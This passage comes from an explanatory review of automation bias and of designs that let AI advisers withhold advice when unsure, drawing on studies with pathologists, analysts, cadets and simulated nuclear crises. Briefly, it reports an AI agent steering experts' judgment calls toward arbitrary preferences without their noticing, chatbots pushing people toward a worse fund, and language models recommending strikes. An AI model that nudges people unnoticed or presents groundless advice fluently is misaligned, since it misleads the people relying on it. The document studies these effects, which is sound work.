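In the fifth experiment, the advice appeared automatically, and unpaid participants declined 1% of questions and got 7% right. Unpaid participants in the fourth experiment, who had to ask for the advice, did slightly better, declining 2% and getting 11% right. These were separate groups, so the difference is weak evidence that showing advice more prominently does extra harm.

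These results show how people behave when a machine gives a brief answer it has no grounds for. No group received hedged answers, so the results don't show whether hedging would have helped. The model was also wrong almost every time, and the researchers acknowledge that nobody knows whether an AI that was usually right would reduce "I don't know" responses as much.

### Pathologists and an imperfect AI

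Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts, more than half of them with over 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue, a task they do routinely. After a two-week break, the experts did it again with estimates from a working AI program, which was highly accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest. In each round, the experts had a 10-second countdown for half of the images.

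The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the level needed for one kind of DNA test. In 38 of the 560 AI-assisted assessments, or about 7%, the AI was wrong and an expert who had been correct without it switched to the wrong side.

The 7% is a share of all 560 cases, including those in which the AI was right or the expert was wrong from the start. The most important rate for an inversion is how often experts gave way when they were right and the AI was wrong. That rate must be higher than 7%. If there were 140 such cases, for example, experts would have given way in 27% of them.

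Another 29 assessments changed from wrong to correct as experts moved towards the AI, so by the 25% threshold, changes towards the AI did slightly more harm than good. Yet the experts' average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. Advice can improve estimates on average and still worsen decisions that depend on a threshold. Some of the 38 changes may also be ordinary variation, because no group repeated the task without AI.

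These reversals were equally common with and without the countdown, at 19 in 280 assessments each. But the estimates in those cases were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points under time pressure, compared with 19.4 without it. With so few cases, this difference is only suggestive. Across all images, the experts relied on the AI more when they were short of time. Their average reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54, on a scale where 0 means ignoring the AI and 1 means adopting its estimate.

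### Analysts and an agent's arbitrary preference

Some questions have more than one defensible answer, so the adviser cannot be wrong in the usual sense. *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, reports a trial with 50 practitioners of causal inference, the statistics of cause and effect. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes the trial as a test of whether experts still make the important decisions when working with Claude Code, the company's AI agent.

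Each analyst spent about an hour estimating how much an advisory programme had helped farms in a fictional cooperative, then recommended expanding or ending the programme. The analysts had to make four methodological decisions, such as which measure of productivity to use. For each decision, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the agent had hidden instructions to stay honest, not to falsify data and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

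The analysts chose the agent's option in 86% of these decisions. They would have matched it 50% of the time by chance, so not all of these matches were due to the agent. If the analysts followed the agent in some decisions and chose independently in the rest, they would have followed it in 72%, because half of the other 28% would match by chance. Even analysts who had already taken a side were far more likely to switch if the agent favoured the other one.

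The effect on the final recommendation is less certain. The agent's preference shifted the recommendation by 17 percentage points, but this was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.069). In an exploratory analysis, the agent's assigned preferences alone predicted 82% of final recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. KIberblick notes that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started.

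Most analysts did not seem to notice how much they had relied on the agent. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated its arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

Both options were reasonable, so following the agent was not a mistake. The trial is still relevant to inversion because the agent made a real case for one option with no evidence-based reason to prefer it, and the analysts mostly followed its advice. An honest adviser could have told them that the options were about equally good. The trial did not include such an adviser, so it can't show how much difference that would make.

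People can show similar deference even when one option is clearly better. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, had participants choose between two virtual index funds, one of which was strictly better. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of optimal choices by more than 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund lowered it by almost 30. Participants followed the chatbot just as much when they knew a bank with an interest in the outcome had provided it. Advice from people who were paid to promote a fund had a smaller effect than the chatbot's.

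### Is reliance greatest on hard cases?

An inversion would do the most harm if people relied on the machine most when its advice was most uncertain. Suppose a doctor is right about 65% of unusual patients and the infection program about 50%. If the doctor follows the program on 30% of these patients, chosen at random, accuracy falls to 60.5%. If the doctor follows it on 70% because they seem difficult, accuracy falls to 54.5%. Relying on the program more in hard cases would make sense only if it were more accurate than the doctor in those cases.

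Some evidence suggests that people rely on machines more when they doubt themselves. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, cite research in which low self-confidence made people more willing to use AI advice. The pathologists in the tumour study also relied on the AI slightly more when they had been less confident judging without it. Each step down a five-point confidence scale went with an increase of 0.03 on the 0-to-1 reliance scale, so going from complete confidence to none would add only about 0.12. This estimate is uncertain, and the true effect could be close to zero. Reliance rose more with inexperience, by 0.06 for each step down through four bands of experience.

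The other experiments provide limited evidence about the effect of difficulty. Marcoccia and colleagues used only hard questions, so they had no easy ones for comparison. Their participants also gave up answers that many of them would have got right without AI, and Greubel and colleagues found strong effects on a choice with an objectively better option. People clearly also defer in cases they can judge.

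Cases that are hard for a person may be easy for a machine, and vice versa. None of these studies compared how much people relied on the machine when it had plenty of evidence with how much they did when it had little. People probably rely on machines somewhat more when they themselves are unsure, and they do not seem to become reliably more sceptical when the machine should be unsure. A system that recommends more strongly as its uncertainty rises could do harm even if people relied on it equally in easy and hard cases.

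### Evidence from the military

Military decision-support systems are an obvious place to worry about automation bias, but some experiments with military personnel have found surprisingly little of it.

#### West Point cadets

Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 university-educated civilians aged 25 or under from nine countries. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received a recommendation from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the recommendation was right.

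On the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and civilians 9.0%. These shares include rounds in which the AI was right. When the researchers looked only at rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as age and AI knowledge, they estimated rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians.

The study also reports that participants rejected correct advice in 44.4% of the cadets' rounds and 45.1% of the civilians', and concludes that algorithm aversion was much more common than automation bias. That conclusion seems doubtful. The study counts 229 rejections of correct advice among the cadets, though the AI should have been right in only about 258 of their 516 rounds. It treats correct advice as rejected whenever a participant did not switch answers. But cadets had identified 77% of aircraft correctly in practice, so many of them had probably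 given the right answer already and had nothing to change. The true rate of aversion could therefore be much lower.

Military training may explain why cadets did better on wrong advice, but the study cannot prove it. The civilians were tested in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after AI tools had become much more familiar, and fewer than half of the invited cadets took part. Neither AI knowledge nor accuracy in practice significantly predicted who followed wrong advice, so the reason for the gap is unclear.

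The finding most relevant to inversion is that cadets changed their answers more often when the adviser was described as extensively tested (8.5% of rounds) than when it was described as still in testing (4.6%). The matched civilians hardly distinguished between the two. Designers usually want people to respond as the cadets did, but this response would work against users of a system that appeared most reliable when it was most uncertain.

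#### Israeli personnel

*Black Box Warfare* tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a close replica of a real AI targeting system (abstract in Schneier on Security, *AI for Military Support*, 2026). It found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Explaining the AI's recommendations reduced the aversion and led to more thoughtful evaluation.

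This is important evidence against the assumption that soldiers approve whatever a machine recommends. But refusing a recommended strike is not always an error, because human reviewers may be there to refuse when the recommendation is doubtful and many bystanders could die. Greater acceptance after an explanation is an improvement only if the recommendations are good.

#### A simulated nuclear warning

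Another simulation of a military decision found clear automation bias, though mostly in people without military expertise. In *AI-nuclear integration*, Tao gave 113 participants five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea. For each crisis, they saw 25 early-warning indicators and had 105 seconds to decide whether to launch a pre-emptive nuclear strike. Two of the three groups also saw a risk assessment that supposedly came from an AI.

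After each of the first four crises in one experiment, participants learned whether North Korea had launched. In the fifth, the indicators did not look alarming, but the AI put the chance of an attack at 67% and recommended a strike. Among participants whose AI had been reliable until then, 31.4% launched a strike, compared with 8.8% of those without AI. Among those whose AI had earlier given an absurdly high risk for a harmless situation, 9.1% did.

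Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing how people respond to an inversion, because the AI recommended a drastic action when the visible evidence was weak. Its main weakness is its small sample, since the 31.4% represents about eleven people. In addition, 68% of all participants reported no significant relevant expertise. No group received human advice, so participants might have followed a trusted human analyst just as readily.

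Tao gave the same task to two older language models, with ten runs in each condition. Without AI advice, neither launched in the final crisis. After reliable AI advice, GPT-3.5 launched in nine runs and GPT-4 in four. A second model may therefore be a poor safeguard if it receives the first model's recommendation before giving its own.

#### Real incidents

In real incidents, people have also both rejected correct machine advice and relied on faulty advice. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's AEGIS combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. In 2003 two accidents involving Patriot missile systems killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute them partly to an error in an automated decision aid and partly to an established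 practice of defaulting to the automated settings. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita attribute the difference between the two cases to organisational policy, because the Army's handling of Patriot favoured the machine and the Navy's handling of AEGIS favoured the human.

An operator's apparent automation bias may also reflect a commander's decision. Early reports on Lavender, an Israeli targeting system used in Gaza, suggested operators had only seconds to review each target. Kahn and colleagues think this is probably wrong and say the system's use reflected the confidence levels commanders had accepted. An operator who follows a rule to approve targets above a low confidence threshold may not be over-trusting the machine.

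US forces reportedly used Palantir's Maven targeting system extensively in the war on Iran that the United States and Israel began in February 2026. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes press accounts that cite US officials and blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). There is no public evidence that Maven's recommendations became stronger as its information got worse, so the strike is not a known case of inversion.

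### What could reconcile the results?

Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers measured reliance and when they showed people the advice.

| Experiment | Own answer before advice? | Result | Share of what? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marcoccia and colleagues | Not required | 3% declined with AI, 44% without | Questions in one of five experiments |
| Rosbach and colleagues | Yes, in an earlier round | 7% went from correct to wrong | All AI-assisted assessments |
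| Herdagdelen and colleagues | Not required | 86% matched the agent | Methodological decisions, with 50% expected by chance |
| Kahn and colleagues, cadets | Yes, just before | 3.9% switched to a wrong answer | Easier rounds with AI advice, right or wrong |
| Tao | Not required | 31.4% launched | Participants whose AI had been reliable |

The two lowest figures come from experiments in which people first answered alone. Doing so may protect people against bad advice by giving them something to compare it with. But these two experiments also used the strictest definitions of an error. The pathologists' figure was only 7%, but they gave the AI's estimates nearly as much weight as their own.

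Higher stakes seem to make people more careful, at least when they feel real. Stakes of just ten cents an answer led participants in the film experiments to override the AI more often, and the Israeli personnel were most reluctant when a strike could kill many bystanders. The stakes in Tao's simulation were extremely high but imaginary, and nobody in it would have to answer for a launch. Skitka and Mosier's work on accountability suggests that this lack of accountability matters.

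Expertise gives only limited protection against bad advice. More experienced pathologists relied on the AI less, but the 50 analysts, also experts, followed the agent most of the time. This may be because a pathologist can compare an estimate with the cells in the image, while an analyst choosing between two defensible methods has nothing to check the agent's recommendation against. Reliance also varies with knowledge of AI. In Horowitz and Kahn's survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, people who knew least about AI were slightly averse to it, while automation bias appeared among those who knew a little and levelled off among those who knew most.

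Time pressure cannot be the main reason people defer to machine advice. The analysts had about an hour and deferred heavily, while the cadets had seconds for their first answers and rarely switched to wrong ones. Rosbach and colleagues cite some earlier studies in which time pressure increased reliance and others in which it decreased. A countdown may lead people to accept the machine's answer or keep their own, depending on which is quicker.

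People's responses may depend more on whether the machine advises them to act or to refrain than on aversion to algorithms. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people blame harmful actions more than equally harmful inaction. A soldier who refuses a recommended strike may therefore be avoiding responsibility for a killing, and might willingly follow the same system if it advised holding fire. Researchers would need to test both kinds of advice from one system to separate this effect from algorithm aversion. If people do resist drastic advice more, users could find it harder to catch inversions that make a system recommend routine steps too often or too firmly than inversions that make it recommend something extreme.

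A system's track record may also matter. At West Point, the advice was wrong about half the time, and on the easier rounds participants could see the features they needed to check it. Tao's AI had been right four times in a row before its bad recommendation, and a single earlier failure brought launches back to the level without AI. Most systems in real use are closer to the reliable version of Tao's AI, because hospitals and armies would not keep a program that was wrong half the time. Their users may go months without seeing a serious error, which leaves them poorly prepared for the rare case in which the system gives firm advice based on almost no evidence.

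## How can a system be built to withhold advice when it is unsure?

Users of a mostly reliable system are poorly prepared to catch its rare groundless recommendations, so a designer may prefer a system that withholds them. Such a system needs a gate, a test that determines for each case whether the user gets a recommendation. The gate can be based on the estimated probability, a comparison with the user's own skill, how familiar the case is, or whether several models agree. But every gate needs some measure of the system's uncertainty, and a bad measure may let through the recommendations the gate was meant to stop.

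### Chow's rule

The oldest gate adds a third option to the cost calculation for antibiotics. Besides recommending treatment or staying silent, the infection program can refer the patient to a doctor without favouring either. Let a referral cost 0.5, which covers the doctor's time, the delay and the mistakes the doctor will still sometimes make. With a false alarm at 1 and a miss at 9, as before, the expected losses are:

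- 1 − *p* for recommending treatment
- 9*p* for silence
- 0.5 for referral

Referral is best when the expected losses of the other two options both exceed 0.5, which happens when *p* is between 0.056 and 0.5. This is Chow's rule, named after C. K. Chow, who published on the problem in 1957 and 1970. For a patient with *p* = 0.12, the program previously did best to advise antibiotics, but it now refers the patient to the doctor because treatment has an expected loss of 0.88. If the loss from a referral were more than 0.9, the program should never refer anyone, because the better of the other two options never has an expected loss above that.

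When either kind of error carries a loss of 1 and a referral carries a loss of *c*, the program should abstain if *p* is between *c* and 1 − *c*. As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, the program only has to place *p* on the right side of each threshold, not estimate its exact value. With *c* = 0.2, it gives the same answer at 0.88 as at 0.96 because both are above 0.8.

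*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) notes that Chow's rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice. When the estimates contain errors, a different rule can do better. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) proposes a separate threshold for each class. Suppose the infection program gives *p* = 0.03 for a group of patients, 20% of whom are infected. It stays silent, at an average cost of 1.8 per patient, when a referral would have cost 0.5. Like the simple cost threshold, Chow's rule also ignores how much evidence supports the estimate.

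Whatever rule a system uses to decide when to withhold advice, it has to display a message when it refers a case, not just stay silent. On Air France flight 447, silence from the stall warning could mean either "no stall" or "no valid reading". Similarly, a doctor who sees an empty screen will probably assume that the patient has no infection.

### Selective prediction

Chow's rule requires a numerical penalty for each error and each referral. These penalties are often hard to set, so *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) uses error rates instead. In selective prediction, the model answers only when its confidence is above a threshold. Coverage is the share of cases it answers, and selective risk is its error rate on those cases. The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage for every possible threshold.

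The table shows two hypothetical programs that each diagnose 1,000 patients and get 140 wrong. Each row includes only the answers with the highest confidence.

| Coverage | Program A: wrong answers | Error rate | Program B: wrong answers | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 140 of 1,000 | 14.0% | 140 of 1,000 | 14.0% |
| 80% | 60 of 800 | 7.5% | 100 of 800 | 12.5% |
| 60% | 24 of 600 | 4.0% | 70 of 600 | 11.7% |
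| 40% | 8 of 400 | 2.0% | 50 of 400 | 12.5% |
| 20% | 2 of 200 | 1.0% | 40 of 200 | 20.0% |

Program A's confidence is a good guide to whether its answers are correct, so raising the confidence required to show an answer steadily lowers the error rate among the answers shown. Program B assigns extremely high confidence to its answers for some unusual patients, and many of those answers are wrong. Raising its threshold lowers the error rate a little at first, then increases it. At the strictest settings, the doctor sees only the answers that are wrong most often.

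*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes two ways to choose the threshold. A hospital can cap the error rate and maximise coverage, or set the coverage and minimise errors. If it accepts a 4% error rate, program A can answer 60% of patients. If its doctors have time to review only 200 patients in 1,000, program A must answer the other 80% and will get 7.5% of those wrong.

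Geifman and El-Yaniv's method follows the first approach. It sorts a set of cases with known answers by the network's confidence, then searches for a confidence threshold that meets the target error rate. For each candidate threshold, it calculates an upper limit on the true error rate, allowing for sampling error. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, their network got about 6.5% wrong when it answered every one. With a target of 1%, it answered 79% of new photographs and got 0.9% of those wrong. The limit holds with 99.9% probability, provided new cases come from the same population as the sample.

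Because the threshold is set from observed errors, the confidence scores only have to rank the cases properly and don't have to be calibrated. This method could suit language models, since Kumaran and colleagues found that GPT-4o's token probabilities predicted its errors better than its own decisions to skip questions did.

### Learning to defer

Chow's rule applies the same penalty to every referral, but doctors are more accurate with some patients than with others. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) therefore proposed learning to defer, in which the system also learns how well the person does on each kind of case. They imagine a program that detects melanoma but is often wrong about non-pigmented melanomas. Chow's rule would refer these cases to the doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the program should answer despite its uncertainty.

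In the usual version, the system refers case *x* when

P(the person is right | *x*) ≥ P(the model's best answer is right | *x*).

To train a system to refer cases to a person, developers need records of people's decisions on the training cases. They score the model and the person together, counting an error whenever the model answers wrongly or refers a case that the person gets wrong. Madras and colleagues proved that ordinary rejection is a special case of this method, in which the person's expected loss is the same for every case.

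A system trained this way may give advice more often on a kind of case it handles poorly, because people handle it even worse. This inversion would be justifiable if no better option exists, but the doctor still needs to know that the program's answer is unreliable.

In this set-up, the model's answer is final when it gives one, whereas in decision support a doctor can combine the model's advice with other evidence. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) shows that handing over a case completely can lose useful information. In its artificial task, the machine has one feature of a case and the person has another. Neither can reliably classify the case alone, so combining the two features works better than leaving the decision to either one. On a ward, the program might have the blood results while the doctor can see a rash. Asking the doctor about the rash could then be more useful than handing over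 the whole case.

Referrals also take up people's time, and a better measure of uncertainty can reduce them. Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2022), in *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis*, added such a measure to a system that detects fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays. The system then referred 36% of patients instead of 69%, with the same F1 score of 0.96 (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms).

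A person's skill also varies. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a mammography study of 197 radiologists whose specificity fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. This does not prove that they got worse overall, because specificity can fall when radiologists call more scans suspicious. But most systems that learn to defer would not detect a real decline. Mou and colleagues built one that tracks whether the person's recent answers were right. It outperformed standard versions on photographs, chest X-rays and hate speech, though the experts were simulated.

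In a hospital, confirming a diagnosis may take weeks, so the system would often have to assess a radiologist's current performance from old results. A radiologist might also be surprised to get more advice late in the morning, even though the program has no more information than it had earlier.

### Conformal prediction sets

Conformal prediction replaces the single answer with a set of possible answers and guarantees how often the set contains the right one. Suppose a hospital has 99 past patients with known diagnoses who were not in the program's training data. The hospital records the probability that the program gave to each patient's correct diagnosis, and the 90th highest is 30%. For a new patient, the set contains every diagnosis to which the program gives at least 30%. If the program gives 65% to infection and 35% to no infection, the set contains both, so the gate refers the patient.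 If it gives 85% and 15%, the set contains only infection, and the program can recommend treatment.

The set contains the correct diagnosis at least 90% of the time. If the new patient comes from the same population as the other 99, the new patient is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, and the set misses the correct diagnosis only if that patient lands in the last ten. This guarantee doesn't depend on the model's calibration. A poor model still satisfies it, but needs larger sets, which lead to more referrals.

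The guarantee holds only on average over patients. Out of 1,000 patients, the sets might contain the right diagnosis for 855 of 900 familiar ones (95%) and 45 of 100 unusual ones (45%). That meets a 90% guarantee exactly, but more than half of the sets for unusual patients omit the right diagnosis.

The 90% reliability is also an average over all sets, including those that lead to a referral. Suppose the set contains both diagnoses for 300 of the 1,000 patients. Those sets cannot be wrong, so all 100 misses fall among the 700 patients for whom the program makes a recommendation. Its recommendations are therefore wrong about 14% of the time, although the hospital asked for 90% reliability. A designer who wants to limit errors on the recommendations themselves has to set the threshold for those cases directly.

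Both *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) and *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) build gates from conformal prediction. The second works with any model and uses conformal prediction to choose among several experts without extra training. That could help on a ward where staff change often, because nobody has to retrain the system for each new doctor.

### Detecting unfamiliar cases

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes between ambiguity rejection and novelty rejection. A patient is ambiguous if similar patients sometimes had the infection and sometimes did not, and novel if the program has seen few or no similar patients. This is close to the difference between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty.

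The gates described so far rely on the model's own output, so they mostly catch ambiguous cases. ReLU networks can give near-certain answers far from their training data, and Chow's rule, a confidence threshold and a conformal set would all let those answers through.

A novelty gate examines the input instead. The simplest version checks each value against a permitted range, such as QCovid's age limits, but it can miss unusual combinations. For a program trained on patients of all ages, a resting heart rate of 70 and an age of two days are each within range, but a newborn with a heart rate of 70 may be in serious danger. A more thorough gate measures how far a patient is from the most similar patients in the training data and abstains when that distance is too large.

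Strict novelty gates can reject many ordinary patients. If a program has 20 independent measurements and abstains whenever any of them is outside the range that covers 99% of patients, it will abstain on 18% of typical patients. Distance measures also count medically irrelevant differences, such as an unusual postcode. Given these problems and the poor results in Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà's tests on medical records, a novelty gate seems most dependable when designers already know which kinds of patients or images the program cannot handle.

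### Disagreement between models

A designer can also run several models and abstain when they disagree. *F-DACE* (Dey, 2026) applies this approach to advising retailers on whether a price cut will raise sales. The effect is hard to estimate because shops often cut prices when sales would have changed anyway, such as during holidays. Three statistical methods each estimate it: a causal forest, a linear regression, and a fixed-effects regression that removes lasting differences between shops and changes that affect all shops in the same week.

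F-DACE is a graded rule for combining estimates from the three methods. It scores each estimate for precision and for its results on diagnostic checks, and lowers the total support when the estimates disagree. It recommends a markdown only if support for it is at least 0.65 and support against it is below 0.35. It must abstain, regardless of the other scores, when there is a problem such as a failed check or two informative estimates that point in opposite directions. Under a much simpler rule, unanimity, the system acts only if all three methods reach the same verdict.

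Dey compared these rules on 180 simulated datasets, where the true effect was known:

| Method | Reached a decision | False recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 85.6% | 35.6% |
| Causal forest | 83.3% | 33.3% |
| Majority vote | 83.3% | 33.3% |
| Fixed-effects regression | 67.8% | 16.7% |
| F-DACE | 67.2% | 17.2% |
| Unanimity | 66.7% | 16.7% |

F-DACE and unanimity differed on only one dataset, where F-DACE wrongly made a recommendation. Dey still prefers F-DACE because it gives reasons for abstaining and has adjustable thresholds. These features may be useful to a manager who wants to know what went wrong, but a designer who only wants fewer bad recommendations can use unanimity, which is simpler.

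All 30 false recommendations made under unanimity came from the 30 datasets in which a hidden factor affected both markdowns and sales. None of the methods had data on this factor, so they all gave the same wrong answer. The iced probes on flight 447 could mislead the computers in the same way. On the other 150 datasets, F-DACE made false recommendations 0.7% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the causal forest.

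Majority vote did no better than the causal forest alone, probably because the forest and the linear regression both failed to adjust for changes over time and outvoted the method that did. A designer should therefore look for models that fail for different reasons. The fixed-effects regression alone avoided false recommendations as well as requiring unanimity did, but a retailer would not know in advance which method to trust.

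On real Walmart data from 45 shops, F-DACE abstained on all five types of markdown, while a majority vote would have recommended three. Nobody knows the true effects, so abstaining could be sensible caution or a missed opportunity.

#### Getting the abstention to the user

An abstention can also fail to reach the user. In *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems*, Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out that if one component does not pass on a sign of uncertainty, human oversight at the end cannot restore it. This is a particular risk when a language model writes the final answer, because it may turn "no reliable estimate" into fluent advice.

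In Dey's system, a conventional program checks the language model's reply. If F-DACE has abstained and the reply does not acknowledge this, the program replaces the reply with a refusal. In all eight test cases with an abstention or error, the final answer preserved it. Eight cases are very few, but a fixed check seems easier to trust than an instruction to the model.

The language model that graded the answers initially penalised these refusals. On questions about the best markdown, where the system rightly declined to name one, the average relevance score was 0.438 out of 1. With instructions to count justified refusals as relevant, the grader raised the average over all questions from 0.804 to 1.000 for the same answers. A developer optimising for the original score might have removed the system's refusals.

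A system that withholds advice can still ask the user a question or look something up. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *From Passive Metric to Active Signal*, review systems in which a language model does this when its uncertainty is high. They describe simple thresholds for triggering these steps as easy to use but brittle.

### Why a gate may stay open

Designers set thresholds using past cases, and both Geifman and El-Yaniv's limit and the conformal guarantee assume that future cases will be similar. Suppose a hospital lets its program answer when its confidence is at least 95%, because 97% of those answers were right last year. Then a new strain of infection reduces accuracy on such answers to 60%. If the program's confidence stays at 95%, it will keep answering. A drop this large is plausible, given how badly calibrated Hoffmann and Klein's standard network was on later brain scans.

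If the program's confidence rises on the new patients, it will refer fewer of them. Staff who watch only the number of referrals could conclude that the program has improved. Agreement between models may not help either, because models trained on the same old records can all be wrong at the same time.

A gate can also perform poorly without any change in the data. In *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026) tested models that predict 25 conditions in intensive-care patients from medical records, chest X-rays or both. Their gate removed the predictions with the highest entropy, a measure of uncertainty that peaks when the predicted probability is 50%. They measured performance by AUROC, which a good gate should raise. AUROC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient with the condition than to a random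 patient without it.

AUROC fell for all five standard models when a gate withheld their uncertain predictions. For MedFuse, which uses both records and X-rays, AUROC was 0.739 on all patients but averaged 0.705 across gate settings. The researchers attribute the drop to poor calibration for patients who have a condition, especially a rare one. Giving rare conditions more weight in training reduced the calibration error, but the gains in performance under the gate varied by condition and were rarely statistically significant.

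The explanation is less certain than the result. The researchers calculated calibration error only on patients who had the condition, so even a perfectly calibrated model can have a large error. If 5% of patients have a condition and a model gives everyone a 5% risk, the model is calibrated, but its error among those who have the condition is 95 percentage points. The link the researchers found between calibration error and poor performance under the gate may therefore partly reflect how rare each condition is.

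The fall in AUROC may not mean that patients would be worse off. At the strictest settings, so few patients with a condition remain that AUROC becomes unreliable. For a rare condition, a model seldom predicts a risk above 50%, so the patients it is most "uncertain" about are those with the highest predicted risk. The gate sends them to a doctor, which may be right, but AUROC is calculated only on the remaining patients and so doesn't capture any benefit from these referrals.

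The study is still a good reason to check a gate separately for each condition. It also suggests a problem with using entropy when one error is much worse than the other. An entropy gate that refers patients whose risk of infection is between 30% and 70% would stay silent about a patient at 10%, for whom silence has an expected loss of 0.9. With the losses used here, Chow's rule would refer that patient.

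### Unequal abstention

A model's predictions are usually less certain for groups that are rare in its training data, so a single threshold may withhold advice from them more often. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) examines whether this could be unlawful in the United Kingdom, using loans and predictions of reoffending as examples. Of two loan applicants with similar finances, one might get a quick decision based partly on the model, while the other waits for a manual review whose result depends more on the individual loan officer.

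The threshold doesn't mention sex or ethnicity, so Sargeant and colleagues think it is unlikely to count as direct discrimination. They see a greater risk of indirect discrimination, in which a neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. A lender could defend the rule as a proportionate way to reduce errors, but would have to explain why less discriminatory options, such as recalibrating the model, were not good enough.

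Their proposed alternative is "selective friction". The loan officer always sees the prediction, and a yellow flag marks the uncertain ones, so everyone goes through the same procedure and no information is lost. The researchers consider this legally preferable, but they ran no experiments and leave open whether it leads to better decisions. They worry most that a loan officer will see a flag on a favourable prediction and refuse the loan because of prejudice or a dislike of uncertainty. They cite research in which most decisions to override a model either were no better than random or favoured groups that already had an advantage.

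Selective friction looks like a weaker remedy for inversion than abstention, because it leaves the doubtful recommendation on the screen, where people may still follow it. Neither remedy works for a group about which the model is wrongly confident, because its estimated uncertainty never reaches the threshold.

A system that withholds advice when its confidence is low can still be overconfident for some groups. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested confidence thresholds on five datasets. In a task about whether one sentence follows from another, letting the model answer only the half of cases where it was most confident raised accuracy from 77% to 95% in the second-worst group, but only from 65% to 75% in the worst. In a task about hair colour, a stricter threshold lowered accuracy in the worst group because the model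 was more often wrong when it was more confident. This is close to an inversion confined to one group, and average accuracy would have hidden it because it improved.

Doctors often treat fluid around the lungs with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube instead of the fluid. It may then fail on patients who have fluid but no tube, who are the ones most likely to need a diagnosis. Jones and colleagues, who give this example, found that when they trained models to be about equally accurate for every group, a stricter threshold for giving advice helped every group. But this training requires knowing which group each case belongs to.

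The harm from unequal abstention depends on what happens after a referral. A patient who gets a specialist's full attention may be better off than one who gets the program's advice, but a loan applicant who waits two weeks for a biased officer is not. Madras and colleagues argue that if the people reviewing cases are biased against a group, a less biased model should refer fewer of that group's cases to them. Setting a separate threshold for each group could also even out referrals, but the program would then give more poorly supported advice to the group it has the least data on. Collecting more data on that group would take longer, but could reduce both referrals and errors.

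## What do people do when the system withholds its advice?

Withholding a doubtful recommendation helps only if the person then decides well without it. Designers seldom observe this directly. They usually collect a model's predictions and people's own decisions separately, then calculate how accurate the two would be as a team. For the cases on which the system would abstain, they fill in the decisions people made with no system at all. This assumes that

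P(the person is right | the person knows the system is abstaining) = P(the person is right | there is no system).

If people decide less accurately after the system abstains, withholding advice can make decisions worse even when past records suggest it would help. Suppose a model is right for 58% of patients of a certain kind, and hospital records show that doctors are right for 62% of them. A system that has learned from those records when to defer will refer these patients to a doctor. But if doctors are right for only 55% of them once they know the system has abstained, the hospital would have done better to use the model's answers.

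### Simulations that rely on the assumption

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) cites several simulations that depend on this assumption. In one, from 2023, 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on 200 MRI scans, once with an AI program and once without. The program raised their accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%. But in 132 of the 8,000 readings, a wrong AI diagnosis misled a clinician who had been right without it. These cases made up 45.5% of the 290 remaining mistakes.

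On the 16 scans where the program estimated the probability of a tear at between about 0.10 and 0.88, it misled clinicians more often than it corrected them. The researchers therefore calculated what would have happened if the program had withheld its diagnosis on those scans, using the answers the clinicians had given without it. Misleading cases would have fallen by 41.7%, from 132 to 77, and helpful corrections by only 3.2%, from 833 to 806. Total mistakes would have fallen from 290 to 265.

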